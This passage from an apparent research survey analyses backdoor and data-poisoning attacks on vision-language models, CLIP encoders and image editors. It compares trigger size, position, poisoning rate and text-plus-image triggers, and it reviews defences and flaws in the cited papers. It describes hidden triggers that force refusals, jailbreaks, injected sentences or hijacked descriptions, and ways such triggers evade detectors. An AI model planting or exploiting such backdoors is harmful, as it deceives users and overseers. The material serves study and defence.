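\eta\le\frac{2\cos\theta}{\kappa}=\frac{2\times0.035}{160{,}000}\approx4.4\times10^{-7}
$$

This is about a tenth of the learning rate in the fine-tuning tests. The comparison is rough because the optimiser in those tests rescales its steps, but it suggests that the theorem alone doesn't explain the experimental result.

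I think alignment causes some of the persistence, because each aim improved survival when the researchers tested it separately. The size of the effect will remain much less certain until someone tests the patches on a clean model.

### Defences against aligned triggers

The tables in *BadCLIP++* don't support its abstract's claim of success above 99.90% under nineteen defences. Eleven are detectors, for which the paper reports no success rate. Four of the other eight left the success rate below 99.90%: CleanerCLIP (96.3%), RoCLIP (97.1%), UBT (98.7%) and SafeCLIP (0.4%). However, SafeCLIP's training also reduced a clean model's accuracy from 59.7% to 20.9%. The attack is still very resistant to most forms of retraining in these tests.

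A defender with access to the training data can try to remove the poisoned pairs before training. Huang, Erfani and colleagues proposed one way to do this in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025). According to *BadCLIP++*, their detector looks for pictures whose embeddings are local outliers, with few others nearby. An aligned trigger should make poisoned pictures harder to detect by placing their embeddings among those of real examples of the target.

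The results fit this, but the advantage is modest. The detector found 94.3% of the poisoned pictures from Blended, 78.3% from BadNets, 72.8% from BadCLIP and 68.4% from BadCLIP++. Detecting more than two thirds is still useful if the detector flags few clean pictures, but the comparison doesn't include how many it flagged.

Poisoned pairs are so rare that a filter's false positives can far outnumber them. Another filter, VDC, uses a vision-language model to check whether each picture matches its caption. It found 58.2% of BadCLIP++'s poisoned pairs and wrongly flagged 29.4% of clean ones. At those rates, in a dataset of 500,000 pairs with 1,500 poisoned, it would catch 873 poisoned pairs and discard almost 147,000 clean ones, so only about 1 in 170 flagged pairs would be poisoned.

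A third filter, PSBD, measures how much a model's prediction changes under random disturbances, then flags the less stable half of the data. It flagged 0.3% of BadCLIP++'s poisoned pictures and 50.4% of clean ones. Random selection would have caught about half of the poisoned pictures, so the filter must be detecting a real difference, but in the wrong direction, since nearly all the poisoned pictures were in the more stable half. The low detection rate may therefore indicate a weakness in the attack rather than a success.

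Flagging the other half would catch 99.7% of the poisoned pictures, leaving about 5 poisoned pairs and 251,000 clean ones. But a defender would struggle to know which half to discard, since the usual rule found 92.8% of the poisoned pictures in the original BadCLIP. Even so, the result contradicts the paper's claim that its poisoned pictures are indistinguishable from clean ones. The tight cluster that helps the trigger persist may also make its predictions unusually stable.

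A similar problem affects the tests of detectors that check pictures when the model is in use. One measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. When 30% of the pictures have triggers, random guesses score about 30%. The lowest possible score belongs to a detector that ranks every triggered picture as less suspicious than every clean one:

$$
1+\frac{0.7\ln0.7}{0.3}\approx16.8\%
$$

The detector BDetCLIP scored 17.4% on BadCLIP++. If that figure is correct, reversing the detector's ranking would separate triggered pictures from clean ones quite well. *BadCLIP++* treats low scores as good detection, which would make sense if the researchers had calculated the scores in reverse, but it also concludes that detection of its own attack was close to random. Someone needs to rerun this test before anyone relies on either interpretation.

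Users who download a finished encoder can't inspect its training data, but they can look for a trigger in the model. DECREE searches for a small pattern that gives many different pictures similar embeddings, and flags the model if the pattern's relative size is below 0.1. In the first BadCLIP paper, the relative size was 0.167 for the clean encoder, between 0.017 and 0.054 for earlier attacks, and 0.136 for BadCLIP. BadVision also escapes detection, with 0.220 compared to a clean encoder's 0.223, but alignment is only part of the reason. Its training procedure also trains the encoder to ignore other noise patterns, which makes the real trigger harder to reconstruct.

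Altering input images may be an easier defense than detecting the backdoor. BadVision acknowledges that the transformations images undergo online could destroy its faint trigger. Such changes would probably be less effective against BadCLIP++'s high-contrast patch, since the patch often worked when printed.

A defender can also try to weaken the learned link between trigger and target. The May 2026 paper on ToBAC proposes bidirectional training for this purpose in unified generators, which produce both text and images. Aligned triggers would be hard for any such defence to counter, because even if it removed the learned link completely, they would still push pictures towards the target as much as they did in the original model.

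## Size, spread, position and number of poisoned examples

An attacker can also make a trigger more effective without aligning it with the target, for example by enlarging it, spreading it over more of the picture or adding it to more training examples. Most papers use their own models, targets and amounts of poisoned data, so their results are hard to compare. *BackdoorVLM*, a benchmark from November 2025, tests twelve attacks under much the same conditions. Three put the trigger in the text, five in the image and four in both.

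The researchers fine-tuned two open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, on 20,000 clean examples and about 200 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of roughly 1%. They trained the language model and the connector but left the vision encoder unchanged. The benchmark covers five goals an attacker might have:

- forced refusal, where the model answers every question with the same refusal;
- malicious injection, where it answers normally and then adds a fixed sentence;
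- jailbreak, where it complies with a harmful request;
- concept substitution, where it calls a car a banana;
- perceptual hijack, where it describes the *Mona Lisa* whatever the picture shows.

### Image triggers at a 1% poisoning rate

Text triggers almost always produced a refusal, but the success of image triggers ranged from 0% to nearly 100%.

| Image trigger | Refusal, LLaVA-1.5 | Refusal, Qwen2.5-VL | Hijack, LLaVA-1.5 | Hijack, Qwen2.5-VL |
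|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise patch | 0.0% | 5.2% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Faint stripes over the whole picture | 0.0% | 14.0% | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Faint cartoon blended over the whole picture | 97.3% | 64.3% | 93.8% | 72.2% |
| Attacker's picture in place of the user's | 99.9% | 94.9% | 98.9% | 79.1% |

The last trigger is the easiest to learn because the picture is always the same and only the question varies. Its 99.9% result is little evidence of how well an attacker could hide a trigger in someone else's photograph. The fifth image attack, Shadowcast, applies only to concept substitution and never succeeded. It was designed to swap similar concepts, and cars and bananas have little in common.

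The blended cartoon succeeded much more often than the patch on both models, but its success rate varied widely between them. For malicious injection, the rate was 93.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and 29.9% on Qwen2.5-VL.

The patch triggered refusals 0.0% of the time, probably because LLaVA-1.5 hadn't learned to detect it. If so, training gives the model both normal answers and refusals for inputs it can't tell apart. Only about 1 in 100 of those answers is a refusal, so a normal answer remains the most likely and the model never refuses.

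The jailbreak results fit this explanation. In these experiments, the training data also included harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. The model trained on the patch complied with 32.3% of harmful requests when the patch was present and 26.1% when it was absent, which suggests that it barely distinguished the two cases. With the blended cartoon, the figures were 95.4% and 0.0%.

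### Whether spread explains the difference

A trigger spread over the whole picture may be easier to learn because the model can recognise it from only part of the pattern. The evidence offered for this comes from Grad-CAM, which estimates which regions of a picture most influence a model's output. The influence was concentrated on the patch itself when the trigger was a patch, but was spread more widely when the trigger was a blended cartoon.

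These maps cover only two pictures and one goal, forced refusal. They also don't show how much of the cartoon is needed to trigger a refusal, which could be tested by covering parts of it and checking whether the model still refuses. The patch's map comes from a model that did refuse, although the patch never caused a refusal on LLaVA-1.5 in the main test. That model was presumably trained on more poisoned data or for longer, so its map can't show why the patch failed at 1%.

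The stripes also don't fit this account well, since they cover the whole picture but did no better than the patch at forcing LLaVA-1.5 to refuse. *BackdoorVLM* attributes this to the models' robustness to such patterns. But the stripes reached 98.8% at a 5% poisoning rate, so LLaVA-1.5 can learn to detect them.

What the trigger shows may matter as much as its spread. LLaVA's CLIP encoder learned from captioned pictures, so it probably represents a cartoon character more distinctly than stripes or random noise. The encoder stayed frozen, so training couldn't improve its representation of the patch. The triggers also differed in position, since the patch moved from picture to picture while the cartoon stayed in place. A better test would compare the cartoon and the noise, each as a small patch and as a faint layer over the whole picture.

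### From 200 poisoned examples to 1,000

With the same parts of LLaVA-1.5 trained, raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% increased the patch's success rate at forcing a refusal from 0.0% to 99.3%. The model refused only 0.1% of the time without the patch, so it had learned to respond to the patch rather than to refuse more often in general. A trigger's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the poisoning rate.

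*BackdoorVLM* separately repeated the weaker image attacks on LLaVA-1.5 at a 5% poisoning rate. Each cell in the table below gives the attack success rate at 1% poisoning, then at 5%.

| Trigger | Forced refusal | Concept substitution | Perceptual hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 0.0% → 99.0% | 17.1% → 71.7% | 0.6% → 65.4% |
| Stripes | 0.0% → 98.8% | 25.1% → 68.3% | 8.6% → 92.3% |
| Blended cartoon | 97.3% → 99.4% | 70.2% → 77.8% | 93.8% → 98.1% |

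For forced refusal, the cartoon's advantage disappears at 5%, but for perceptual hijack, both triggers that cover the whole picture still beat the patch by a wide margin. Spreading the trigger across the picture may therefore help more when the model has to ignore the whole picture than when it only has to produce a fixed sentence.

Longer training can partly make up for a low poisoning rate. In another test at 1%, the patch became much more effective within the first few passes through the data when the attack's goal concerned only the text of the answer, but it remained unreliable for goals that depend on the picture. The 0.0% in the main test therefore also depends on how long the model was trained.

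The poisoning rate can mislead in another way, because the same percentage of a larger dataset contains more poisoned examples. Liang, Liang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (2025), a paper with the same first author as the first BadCLIP, tested several attacks on a dataset of 350,000 examples. They reported success rates of up to 97% with only 0.2% of the data poisoned. That is a fifth of the lower rate in *BackdoorVLM*, but more than three times as many poisoned examples:

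$$
0.002\times350{,}000=700\qquad\qquad 0.01\times20{,}000=200
$$

The two studies used different models and targets, so this doesn't prove that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the poisoning rate. A better test would keep 200 poisoned examples and vary the amount of clean data. If the number matters more, anyone who collects training data from the public gets less protection from adding clean data than they would expect from the lower poisoning rate.

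### Fixed sentences and substituted concepts

The attacker's goal can affect the success rate as much as the choice of trigger does. At a 5% poisoning rate, the blended cartoon, the best trigger in the last table, replaced a car with a banana 77.8% of the time but forced a refusal 99.4% of the time. On Qwen2.5-VL at a 1% poisoning rate, the success rates were 36.3% and 64.3%, respectively.

A refusal is easier to learn than a concept substitution because the model can produce the same words for any picture and question. To substitute a concept, the model has to recognise where "car" belongs in the answer and replace only that word. The training data also contained ordinary answers about cars for inputs without the trigger, so the model had to keep both versions of the concept.

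Part of the difference could come from the scoring. An answer that mentions neither cars nor bananas counts as a failure, even if the trigger changed it. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing questions that the unmodified model answers with one of the two words. The success rate without the trigger also matters more for this goal. At 1%, the patch had a success rate of 17.1%, compared with 0.0% for refusals, but the same model said "banana" 11.2% of the time without the patch.

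The success of perceptual hijack depends heavily on which parts of the model the attacker can train. With the vision encoder frozen, the patch succeeded 59.5% of the time at a 5% poisoning rate, compared with 98.4% when every part was trainable. The success rate for forced refusal rose only from 99.3% to 99.9%. Replacing the whole content of a picture is presumably easier when training can change how the model represents pictures.

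### Patch size and position

TrojVLM is an attack that uses a small patch to add a phrase to captions. In a chapter of the thesis *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) varied the patch's size, position and appearance. The size tests used a 10% poisoning rate and a patch in the upper left corner.

| Side of the patch | Share of a 224 by 224 picture | Success in captions | Success in answers to questions |
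|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 0.05% | 66.4% | 60.2% |
| 10 pixels | 0.2% | 83.1% | 79.0% |
| 20 pixels | 0.8% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| 30 pixels | 1.8% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

Most of the benefit of enlarging the patch comes before it covers 1% of the picture. One possible reason is that a vision encoder divides the picture into small squares and represents each as one token. A 5-pixel patch may change only part of one square, while a 20-pixel patch can fill one completely.

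In *TrojVLM*, raising the poisoning rate from 5% to 30% increased attack success in captions only slightly, from 97.3% to 99.2%. This doesn't conflict with the sharp rise in *BackdoorVLM*, because *TrojVLM* tested no rate below 5%. The attacker also had more control in *TrojVLM*, which changes the training objective, than in *BackdoorVLM*, where the attacker could only add examples to the data.

The patch's appearance seems to have mattered little. Black, white and red squares all worked, as did three strengths of noise, including one that was barely visible.

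Another experiment in the thesis weakens the case for spread, because it shows that a small part of the image can carry the whole trigger once the model has learned it. When Lyu kept only the 1% of image tokens that contained the patch and set the rest to zero, the model still produced the attacker's phrase, followed by a generic description of a man in a white shirt. With every token set to zero, it produced only the generic description.

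The blended trigger, which covers the whole picture, also ruined the rest of the caption. When Lyu applied the older attacks to the same captioning model, the blended trigger succeeded every time on one dataset and a simple patch succeeded 98.0% of the time. But on CIDEr, a score that compares captions with ones that people wrote, the blended trigger got 4.5 and the patch got 101.5. On one set of questions, the blended trigger also succeeded less often, at 75.7% compared with 94.1%. An attacker who wants the rest of the answer to look normal may therefore prefer the patch.

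The patch's position made little difference in the thesis. In captioning, the attack's success rate was between 97.9% and 99.9% with the patch in any of the four corners, in the centre or at random positions. In question answering, random placement lowered the rate to 94.5%, compared with at least 97.6% for the fixed positions.

In each test, Lyu presumably kept the patch in the same position for training and testing. If so, the results show that an attacker can choose almost any position, but not that a patch learned in one corner will work in another.

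### Patches and faint noise in a programmable backdoor

In most backdoors, the attacker chooses the target before training. In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can choose a new target after training by pasting a different small picture into one corner of the input picture. Each poisoned training example also has a small picture in the corner, and its caption describes only that small picture. The small picture changes from one example to the next, so the model learns to describe whatever is in the corner.

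A visible small picture would be easy to spot, so they also disguise it. They compute a pattern that a public vision encoder represents in much the same way as the small picture. One version is a patch that shows nothing recognisable. The other is faint noise added to the corner, with a limit on how much it can change any colour value:

$$
\max_i|\delta_i|\le\frac{8}{255}\quad\text{or}\quad\max_i|\delta_i|\le\frac{16}{255}
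$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to one colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the noise can move each value up or down by at most 8 or 16 levels, about 3% or 6% of the range. Under the stricter limit, a pixel's red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128.

Lin and colleagues tested both disguises at two sizes. For LLaVA-1.6 on photographs from the Flickr8k dataset, the success rates were as follows.

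| Trigger in the corner | 64 by 64 pixels | 32 by 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Visible small picture | 92.0% | 72.3% |
| Unrecognisable patch | 87.7% | 67.7% |
| Noise of at most 16 levels | 86.0% | 55.0% |
| Noise of at most 8 levels | 69.0% | 37.0% |

The smaller triggers cover a quarter of the area. At this size, the visible picture and the patch each lost about 20 percentage points, while both kinds of noise lost more than 30. Small size therefore seems to weaken a trigger more when it is already faint. The two sizes used small pictures from different datasets, but this probably explains little of the difference, because the model described both sets about equally well when it saw the pictures alone.

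These percentages are not comparable to TrojVLM's. Here, an attack succeeds if the model's caption has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to the target caption, measured by a separate text encoder, so the wording can differ. A model without a backdoor also met this standard for 43.3% of the visible small pictures, because it mentioned what it saw in the corner. It did so for 2% or less of the disguised triggers, so nearly all of their success comes from the backdoor.

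The limits of 8 and 16 levels also understate how much the picture changes, because they don't include the slight blur that Lin and colleagues apply to the corner before adding the noise. In a test with one fixed target, noise of at most 8 levels succeeded on 42.3% of new pictures without the blur and 92.2% with it. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that the surrounding image interferes with a faint logo. A defender could look for the blur, since an unusually smooth corner in a detailed photograph would be suspicious.

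Their tests of defences give better evidence about position than the thesis does. An ordinary patch, trained in one place with one target, succeeded 99.8% of the time. Flipping the picture reduced this to 0.0%, as did shrinking it and adding a border. Flipping also mirrors the patch's pattern, so the change of position may not be the only cause of that drop.

The programmable backdoor mostly kept working after both changes. After flipping, the visible small picture still worked 98.7% of the time and the stronger noise 85.7%, although Lin and colleagues had to optimise the noise to withstand such changes. A model that has learned to describe any inserted picture seems to depend less on the exact position than one that has memorised a single patch. Moving the small pictures around during training reduced success only from 92.0% to 90.3%. Flipping is therefore an easy defence against a simple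 patch, but it works poorly against an attacker who has trained the backdoor to handle variation.

### Pictures and answers unlike the training data

An attacker may not know what kind of pictures users will submit. Liang and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the attacker's training data but not the test photographs. They used an image generator to redraw the training pictures in an expressionist or a realist style, and language models to shorten or lengthen the questions and answers. Changing the pictures altered the data most and changing the answers altered it least, as measured by the CLIP similarity between pictures and texts.

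They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model, on each version with a 5% poisoning rate. To measure how well an attack carried over, they in effect divided its success after training on the changed data by its success after training on the original data:

$$
G=\min\left(\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{original}}},\,1\right)
$$

The paper's printed formula swaps the two rates, so a complete loss of success would score 1, but its results fit the version given here. An attack whose success rate falls from 96% to 8% scores about 0.08. The table gives the success rates themselves because a weak attack can score highly. For example, an attack that stays at 20% scores 1.

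| Image trigger | Trained on expressionist pictures | Trained on realist pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Blended image | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Patch optimised for the model (Dual-Key) | 97.4% | 39.9% |
| Smooth low-frequency pattern | 51.5% | 1.0% |
| Pattern generated for each picture | 32.7% | 7.5% |
| Simple patch | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| Slight warping of the picture | 0.8% | 0.9% |

The blended image was the only trigger that worked well in both cases. Liang and colleagues conclude that triggers carry over best when they are distinctive and don't depend on a particular model or picture. The results for warping and the generated patterns, which both depend on the picture, support this, as does the optimised patch's poor result with realist pictures. But the simple patch still failed, even though it doesn't depend on a particular model or picture.

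In a follow-up test that mixed redrawn pictures with original ones in the training data, the simple patch remained effective even when 90% of the pictures were redrawn. The model could evidently detect the patch. The patch probably failed in the table because the model, trained only on redrawn pictures, had learned to respond to the patch and the style together. A small share of ordinary photographs was enough to make it respond to the patch without the style. Most real training sets contain ordinary photographs, so the failure in the table shouldn't reassure a defender.

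Changing the length of the answers, by contrast, generally made the attacks more successful. The researchers suggest that the trigger competes with the rest of the picture, and that changed answers weaken the model's reliance on the rest. As evidence, they show that CLIP similarity fell more for clean examples than for poisoned ones in three image attacks. However, the largest difference totalled only about 94 over roughly 20,000 samples, or less than 0.005 per sample.

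They then designed an attack that blends a simple coloured shape into the part of the picture that matters most for the correct answer. Averaged over three models and both styles, this raised the score $G$ from 0.318 for the simple patch to 0.682. The blended image scored higher, at 0.986, but is harder to hide. On BLIP-2, the new trigger raised the score from 0.01 to 0.26 in one style but lowered it from 0.94 to 0.21 in the other. Because the new attack changed both the trigger's appearance and its position, it is unclear how much the position contributed to the improvement.

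## Text triggers, image triggers and both together

At a 1% poisoning rate, the small noise patch in *BackdoorVLM* never made LLaVA-1.5 refuse a request. After the same amount of training, a single unusual word in the question made it refuse every time. The benchmark's three text triggers are one unusual word, several unusual words and a whole sentence. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5, then on Qwen2.5-VL.

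| Attacker's goal | One word | Several words | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced refusal | 100.0%, 99.9% | 100.0%, 99.9% | 100.0%, 100.0% |
| Malicious injection | 100.0%, 100.0% | 100.0%, 100.0% | 100.0%, 99.6% |
| Jailbreak | 99.7%, 100.0% | 99.9%, 99.7% | 99.9%, 100.0% |
| Perceptual hijack | 98.4%, 99.0% | 98.1%, 97.6% | 99.7%, 99.6% |
| Concept substitution | 73.0%, 77.5% | 61.2%, 69.8% | 53.1%, 18.2% |

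I find the perceptual hijack results the most surprising, because a trigger in the text changes how the model describes the image. One word in the question is enough to make the model describe the *Mona Lisa*, whatever photograph the user sends.

Concept substitution, where a trigger makes the model name one thing as another, is still hard. On LLaVA-1.5, a faint cartoon blended over the picture made the model say "banana" instead of "car" 70.2% of the time, more often than two of the three text triggers did. On Qwen2.5-VL, the sentence trigger worked only 18.2% of the time, and the model said "banana" 8.1% of the time even without the trigger.

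*BackdoorVLM* attributes the advantage of text to the models' greater sensitivity to written instructions. The choice of which parts to train probably contributes too. The researchers trained the language model, which receives the same embedding each time a given word appears. They left the vision encoder, which processes the patch, unchanged. *VL-Trojan* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes a frozen vision encoder as an obstacle to learning ordinary image triggers. Images are at less of a disadvantage when the attacker can also train the encoder. Doing so greatly improved the patch's success at perceptual hijack.

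### Triggers with a word and a patch

An attacker can also design a backdoor that activates only when a word and a visual mark appear together. *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of trigger for models that answer questions about pictures. Its main advantage is stealth. Suppose the word appears by chance in one question in 10,000 and the mark in one picture in 10,000. If the two are independent, they occur together in only one input in 100 million, so a tester is very unlikely to activate the backdoor by accident.

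Getting the model to use both parts of the trigger is difficult. Walmer and colleagues found that the word was far easier to learn than the patch, and that without precautions the model responded only to the word. The backdoor then activates for one input in 10,000 again, and a defender has to search only the text.

In VL-Trojan, the attacker optimises an image patch so that the vision encoder gives triggered pictures similar embeddings, which should make it easier for the rest of the model to learn to recognise them. The text part of the trigger is a short string that the attacker improves character by character.

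*BackdoorVLM* tested both attacks at a 1% poisoning rate, along with two simpler combinations. One combines the unusual word with the noise patch. The other is based on the attack described earlier that blends a coloured shape into the most important part of the picture. It also adds symbols around words in the text. The table gives the results on LLaVA-1.5.

| Goal | Trigger | Text part only | Image part only | Both parts |
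|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced refusal | Word and patch | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Forced refusal | VL-Trojan | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Concept substitution | Word and patch | 74.2% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| Concept substitution | Dual-Key | 22.6% | 9.7% | 36.4% |
| Concept substitution | Symbols and shape | 47.7% | 8.3% | 62.5% |

For forced refusal, these two-part backdoors depend only on the text trigger, and the image has no effect. The success rate with both parts present is 100%, so someone who measured only that rate might conclude that the two-part trigger works perfectly.

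The image part contributes more to concept substitution, perhaps because the model needs the picture to determine where "car" belongs in the answer. The Dual-Key patch also has an advantage in this test because the researchers optimised it to bring the picture's CLIP embedding close to that of the target concept. This makes it an aligned trigger, like those in the BadCLIP attacks. Part of its 9.7% may therefore come from the patch's resemblance to the target rather than from what the model learned during poisoning.

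### Training on examples with one part missing

A model can learn the backdoor without using the patch if the word always predicts the attacker's answer. In a second experiment, *BackdoorVLM* removed that shortcut. For every poisoned example with both the word and the patch, it added one with only the word and one with only the patch, each paired with a normal answer. The table gives the new results for forced refusal.

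| Model | Trigger | Text part only | Image part only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Word and patch | 79.1% | 0.0% | 81.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VL-Trojan | 9.3% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Word and patch | 9.8% | 0.0% | 93.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | VL-Trojan | 5.8% | 0.0% | 98.4% |

*BackdoorVLM* takes the higher rates for text alone as a sign that text still overwhelms the image. I don't think that fits three of these four rows. Adding VL-Trojan's patch to its text trigger raises refusals on LLaVA-1.5 from 9.3% to 98.8%, so the model depends heavily on the patch. The text alone occasionally activates the backdoor, which otherwise needs both parts.

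LLaVA-1.5 with the simple word and patch, by contrast, has nearly the same refusal rate with and without the patch, which suggests that it can't detect the patch. Half of the training examples with the word have a refusal and half have a normal answer, so a model that can't detect the patch has no way to distinguish them. Averaged over every goal except concept substitution, the attack succeeded 50.2% of the time with both parts and 46.8% with the word alone. Both averages are close to what random guessing would give, although the individual goals range from 24.0% to 81.7% with both parts.

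### Whether text dominates or the patch is too weak

The results for LLaVA-1.5 could simply mean that *BackdoorVLM* paired a strong trigger word with a weak image patch. A fair comparison of text and image triggers needs an image trigger that the model can learn when no text trigger is present.

When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL with the patch as a separate trigger, the patch alone made the model refuse only 5.2% of the time. But the same kind of patch raised refusals from 9.8% to 93.6% in the experiment with missing parts, so the model must have been able to detect it.

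A possible reason is that the word changes the odds. Without a word, only about one training example in 100 has a refusal. With the word, and with examples that have only one part, the odds are even. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the model's impression of the patch is faint and makes a refusal only 20 times as likely relative to a normal answer:

$$
\frac{1}{100}\times20=\frac{1}{5}\qquad\qquad\frac{1}{1}\times20=\frac{20}{1}
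$$

The probability of a refusal is only about 17% when the patch is the whole trigger (left), but about 95% when the word is also present (right). A signal that seems to have little effect alone can therefore have a large effect when combined with another.

The model also relies on the text when training is long enough for it to learn the patch. Longer training helped the patch as a separate trigger, as described earlier. But when the patch was paired with a word, the patch alone almost never worked through five passes over the data, and the word alone worked about as well as both together. By the time the model could have learned the patch, the word already predicted the answers, which left almost no error for training to reduce.

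The evidence for this is the high rate for the word alone. The zeros for the image part aren't enough, because an ideal two-part trigger should also score zero when one part is missing. I conclude that the patch was too weak for LLaVA-1.5 at this poisoning rate, and that a model tends to ignore even a usable image part unless the training examples make it necessary. Pairing the word with the blended cartoon, which forced refusals 97.3% of the time on its own, would be an easy way to check this on LLaVA-1.5.

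### Text and visual triggers in image editors

In *TrojanEdit*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared visual and textual triggers on four image editors, including InstructPix2Pix. They poisoned 4% of the training data so that each editor would return a fixed picture, such as a cartoon-like cat, whenever the trigger was present. The table gives averages over the four editors. The last column shows the CLIP similarity between ordinary edits and the original pictures, where a higher score suggests that the editor preserved more of the original.

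| Trigger | Target appeared with the trigger | Target appeared without it | Similarity of ordinary edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best visual (BadDiff) | 71.75% | 2.00% | 82.65 |
| Best textual (BAGM) | 91.75% | 11.50% | 71.75 |
| Weakest textual (BadT2I) | 30.75% | 27.50% | 75.00 |
| Both parts (TrojanEdit) | 97.75% | 0.25% | 81.25 |

The best textual trigger beats the best visual one by 20 percentage points, but the target also appears far more often when the textual trigger is absent than when the visual one is. Subtracting those cases narrows the gap to about 10 points, with 80.25 for text and 69.75 for the image. Textual triggers also don't consistently do better, contrary to what Guo and colleagues claim. BadT2I did worse than all five visual triggers, and most of its apparent successes would have occurred without the trigger.

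A poor result in this comparison for a small white patch or a similar mark also doesn't mean that visual triggers are weak in general. On InstructPix2Pix, BadDiff reached 75.0%, while Chen and colleagues' StegaStamp watermark reached 95.6%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Chen and colleagues used more poisoned data, an added training objective and a different test of success.

Textual triggers appear to do more damage to ordinary editing, but Guo and colleagues' figures don't include an unmodified editor, so it is unclear how much each attack reduced similarity. In *BackdoorVLM*, by contrast, text and image triggers left the models' scores on ordinary questions almost equal.

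A second set of tests targeted a black-and-white style. The similarity scores for these tests are doubtful because, for both BAGM and TrojanEdit, they are identical to the attack success rates in another table on all four editors. At least one set of numbers was probably copied by mistake.

### Making an editor learn both parts

Guo and colleagues initially combined a visual and a textual trigger without any special precautions. On InstructPix2Pix, the text alone produced the target 96.45% of the time, the image alone never did, and both together reached 96.35%. The backdoor therefore depended almost entirely on the text, as in *BackdoorVLM*. The experiments support the introduction of *TrojanEdit*, which describes the stronger part as typically textual, rather than the abstract, which describes it as often visual.

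Their explanation concerns gradients, which determine how far each part of the trigger moves the model's weights during training. If the text produces longer gradients than the image, the text should have more influence on what the model learns. They try to prove that it takes over completely. Let $\Delta\theta_{\text{text}}$ and $\Delta\theta_{\text{vis}}$ be the total changes that the two parts have made to the weights after $T$ steps. The theorem claims that

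$$
\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{\lVert\Delta\theta_{\text{vis}}\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\theta_{\text{text}}\rVert}=0
$$

provided that the text gradient is on average at least $\gamma$ times as long as the image gradient, for some $\gamma$ greater than 1. But the proof ends with a much weaker statement, that the ratio is at most $1/\gamma$. It then concludes that the ratio tends to zero because $\gamma$ is greater than 1, which doesn't follow. If $\gamma$ is 2, the bound still allows the image part to change the weights half as much as the text part, however long training lasts.

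For example, suppose the text requires one weight to move by 2 and the image requires another to move by 1. Each gradient's length equals the distance its weight has left to move, and each step covers a tenth of that distance. The weights have moved by 0.2 and 0.1 after one step and by 0.38 and 0.19 after two, and over many steps they approach 2 and 1. The text gradient is always twice as long as the image gradient, but the model still learns both parts.

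The proof doesn't establish the bound of $1/\gamma$ either. It assumes that the length of a sum of gradients is at least the sum of their lengths, whereas the triangle inequality gives the reverse:

$$
\Bigl\lVert\sum_t G_t\Bigr\rVert\le\sum_t\lVert G_t\rVert
$$

The text gradients could partly cancel, leaving a smaller total change than the proof assumes, just as someone who takes three steps forward and two back ends up only one step from the start. Even a correct result about the size of the changes would not show which trigger works, because a small change to the right weights can be enough. So the theorem doesn't explain the collapse, though uneven gradients could still be part of the cause.

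To correct the imbalance between the text and image gradients, TrojanEdit rescales both at every step. It divides the text gradient by $\rho$, the ratio of the text gradient's length to the image gradient's, and multiplies the image gradient by $\rho$. If the text gradient has length 10 and the image gradient has length 2, then $\rho$ is 5 and the new lengths are 2 and 10, so the imbalance is just as large but now favors the image gradient.

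With the rescaling, the reported success rate on InstructPix2Pix is 0% for each part alone and 98.83% for both together. These are excellent results for a two-part trigger, but the published procedure doesn't account for them. It trains the editor to produce the target from each part alone, which should make either part sufficient. Perhaps the actual training also included examples with one part missing and a normal output, like those in *BackdoorVLM*. Until someone reproduces the result, I would treat it as evidence that editors can learn a two-part trigger, but not that rescaling gradients is how they learn it.

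Guo and colleagues also tested TIJO, a defence that searches for a trigger in the text and image jointly. They report that it fails, with an AUC between 18.73% and 41.24% across the four editors. Random guessing would score 50%, and reversing the detector's ranking in the lowest case would give 81.27%. As with one of the detectors tested on BadCLIP++, the low score may reflect a usable signal or an error in the calculation.

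### Measuring the contribution of each part

Success rates for the text trigger, the image trigger and both together show a collapse clearly when they are close to 0% or 100%. In *When One Modality Rules Them All*, Qitong Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose two measures that also cover the cases in between, and apply them to a version of InstructPix2Pix whose backdoor replaces a face with a picture of a cat.

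Each output first gets a score $v$, which is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the output and the attacker's target, minus the similarity between the output and the normal result. The score is negative for a normal output and positive for one that matches the attacker's target. It is calculated for the same input with no trigger, with only the image part $I$, with only the text part $T$, and with both.

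Trigger Modality Attribution (TMA) is the average difference that a part makes. For the image, it averages the effect of adding the image part to a clean input and the effect of adding it to an input that already has the text part. The calculation for the text is the same with the two parts exchanged:

$$
\phi_I=\tfrac12\bigl[v(I)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(I,T)-v(T)\bigr]
$$

$$
\phi_T=\tfrac12\bigl[v(T)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(I,T)-v(I)\bigr]
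$$

The average applies the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The two attributions always add up to the whole effect, $v(I,T)-v(\varnothing)$.

Cross-Trigger Interaction (CTI) measures whether the parts together do more than the sum of their separate effects:

$$
\mathcal{I}=v(I,T)-v(I)-v(T)+v(\varnothing)
$$

Suppose that the scores are −0.40 with no trigger, −0.39 with the image part, 0.55 with the text part and 0.55 with both. Then

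$$
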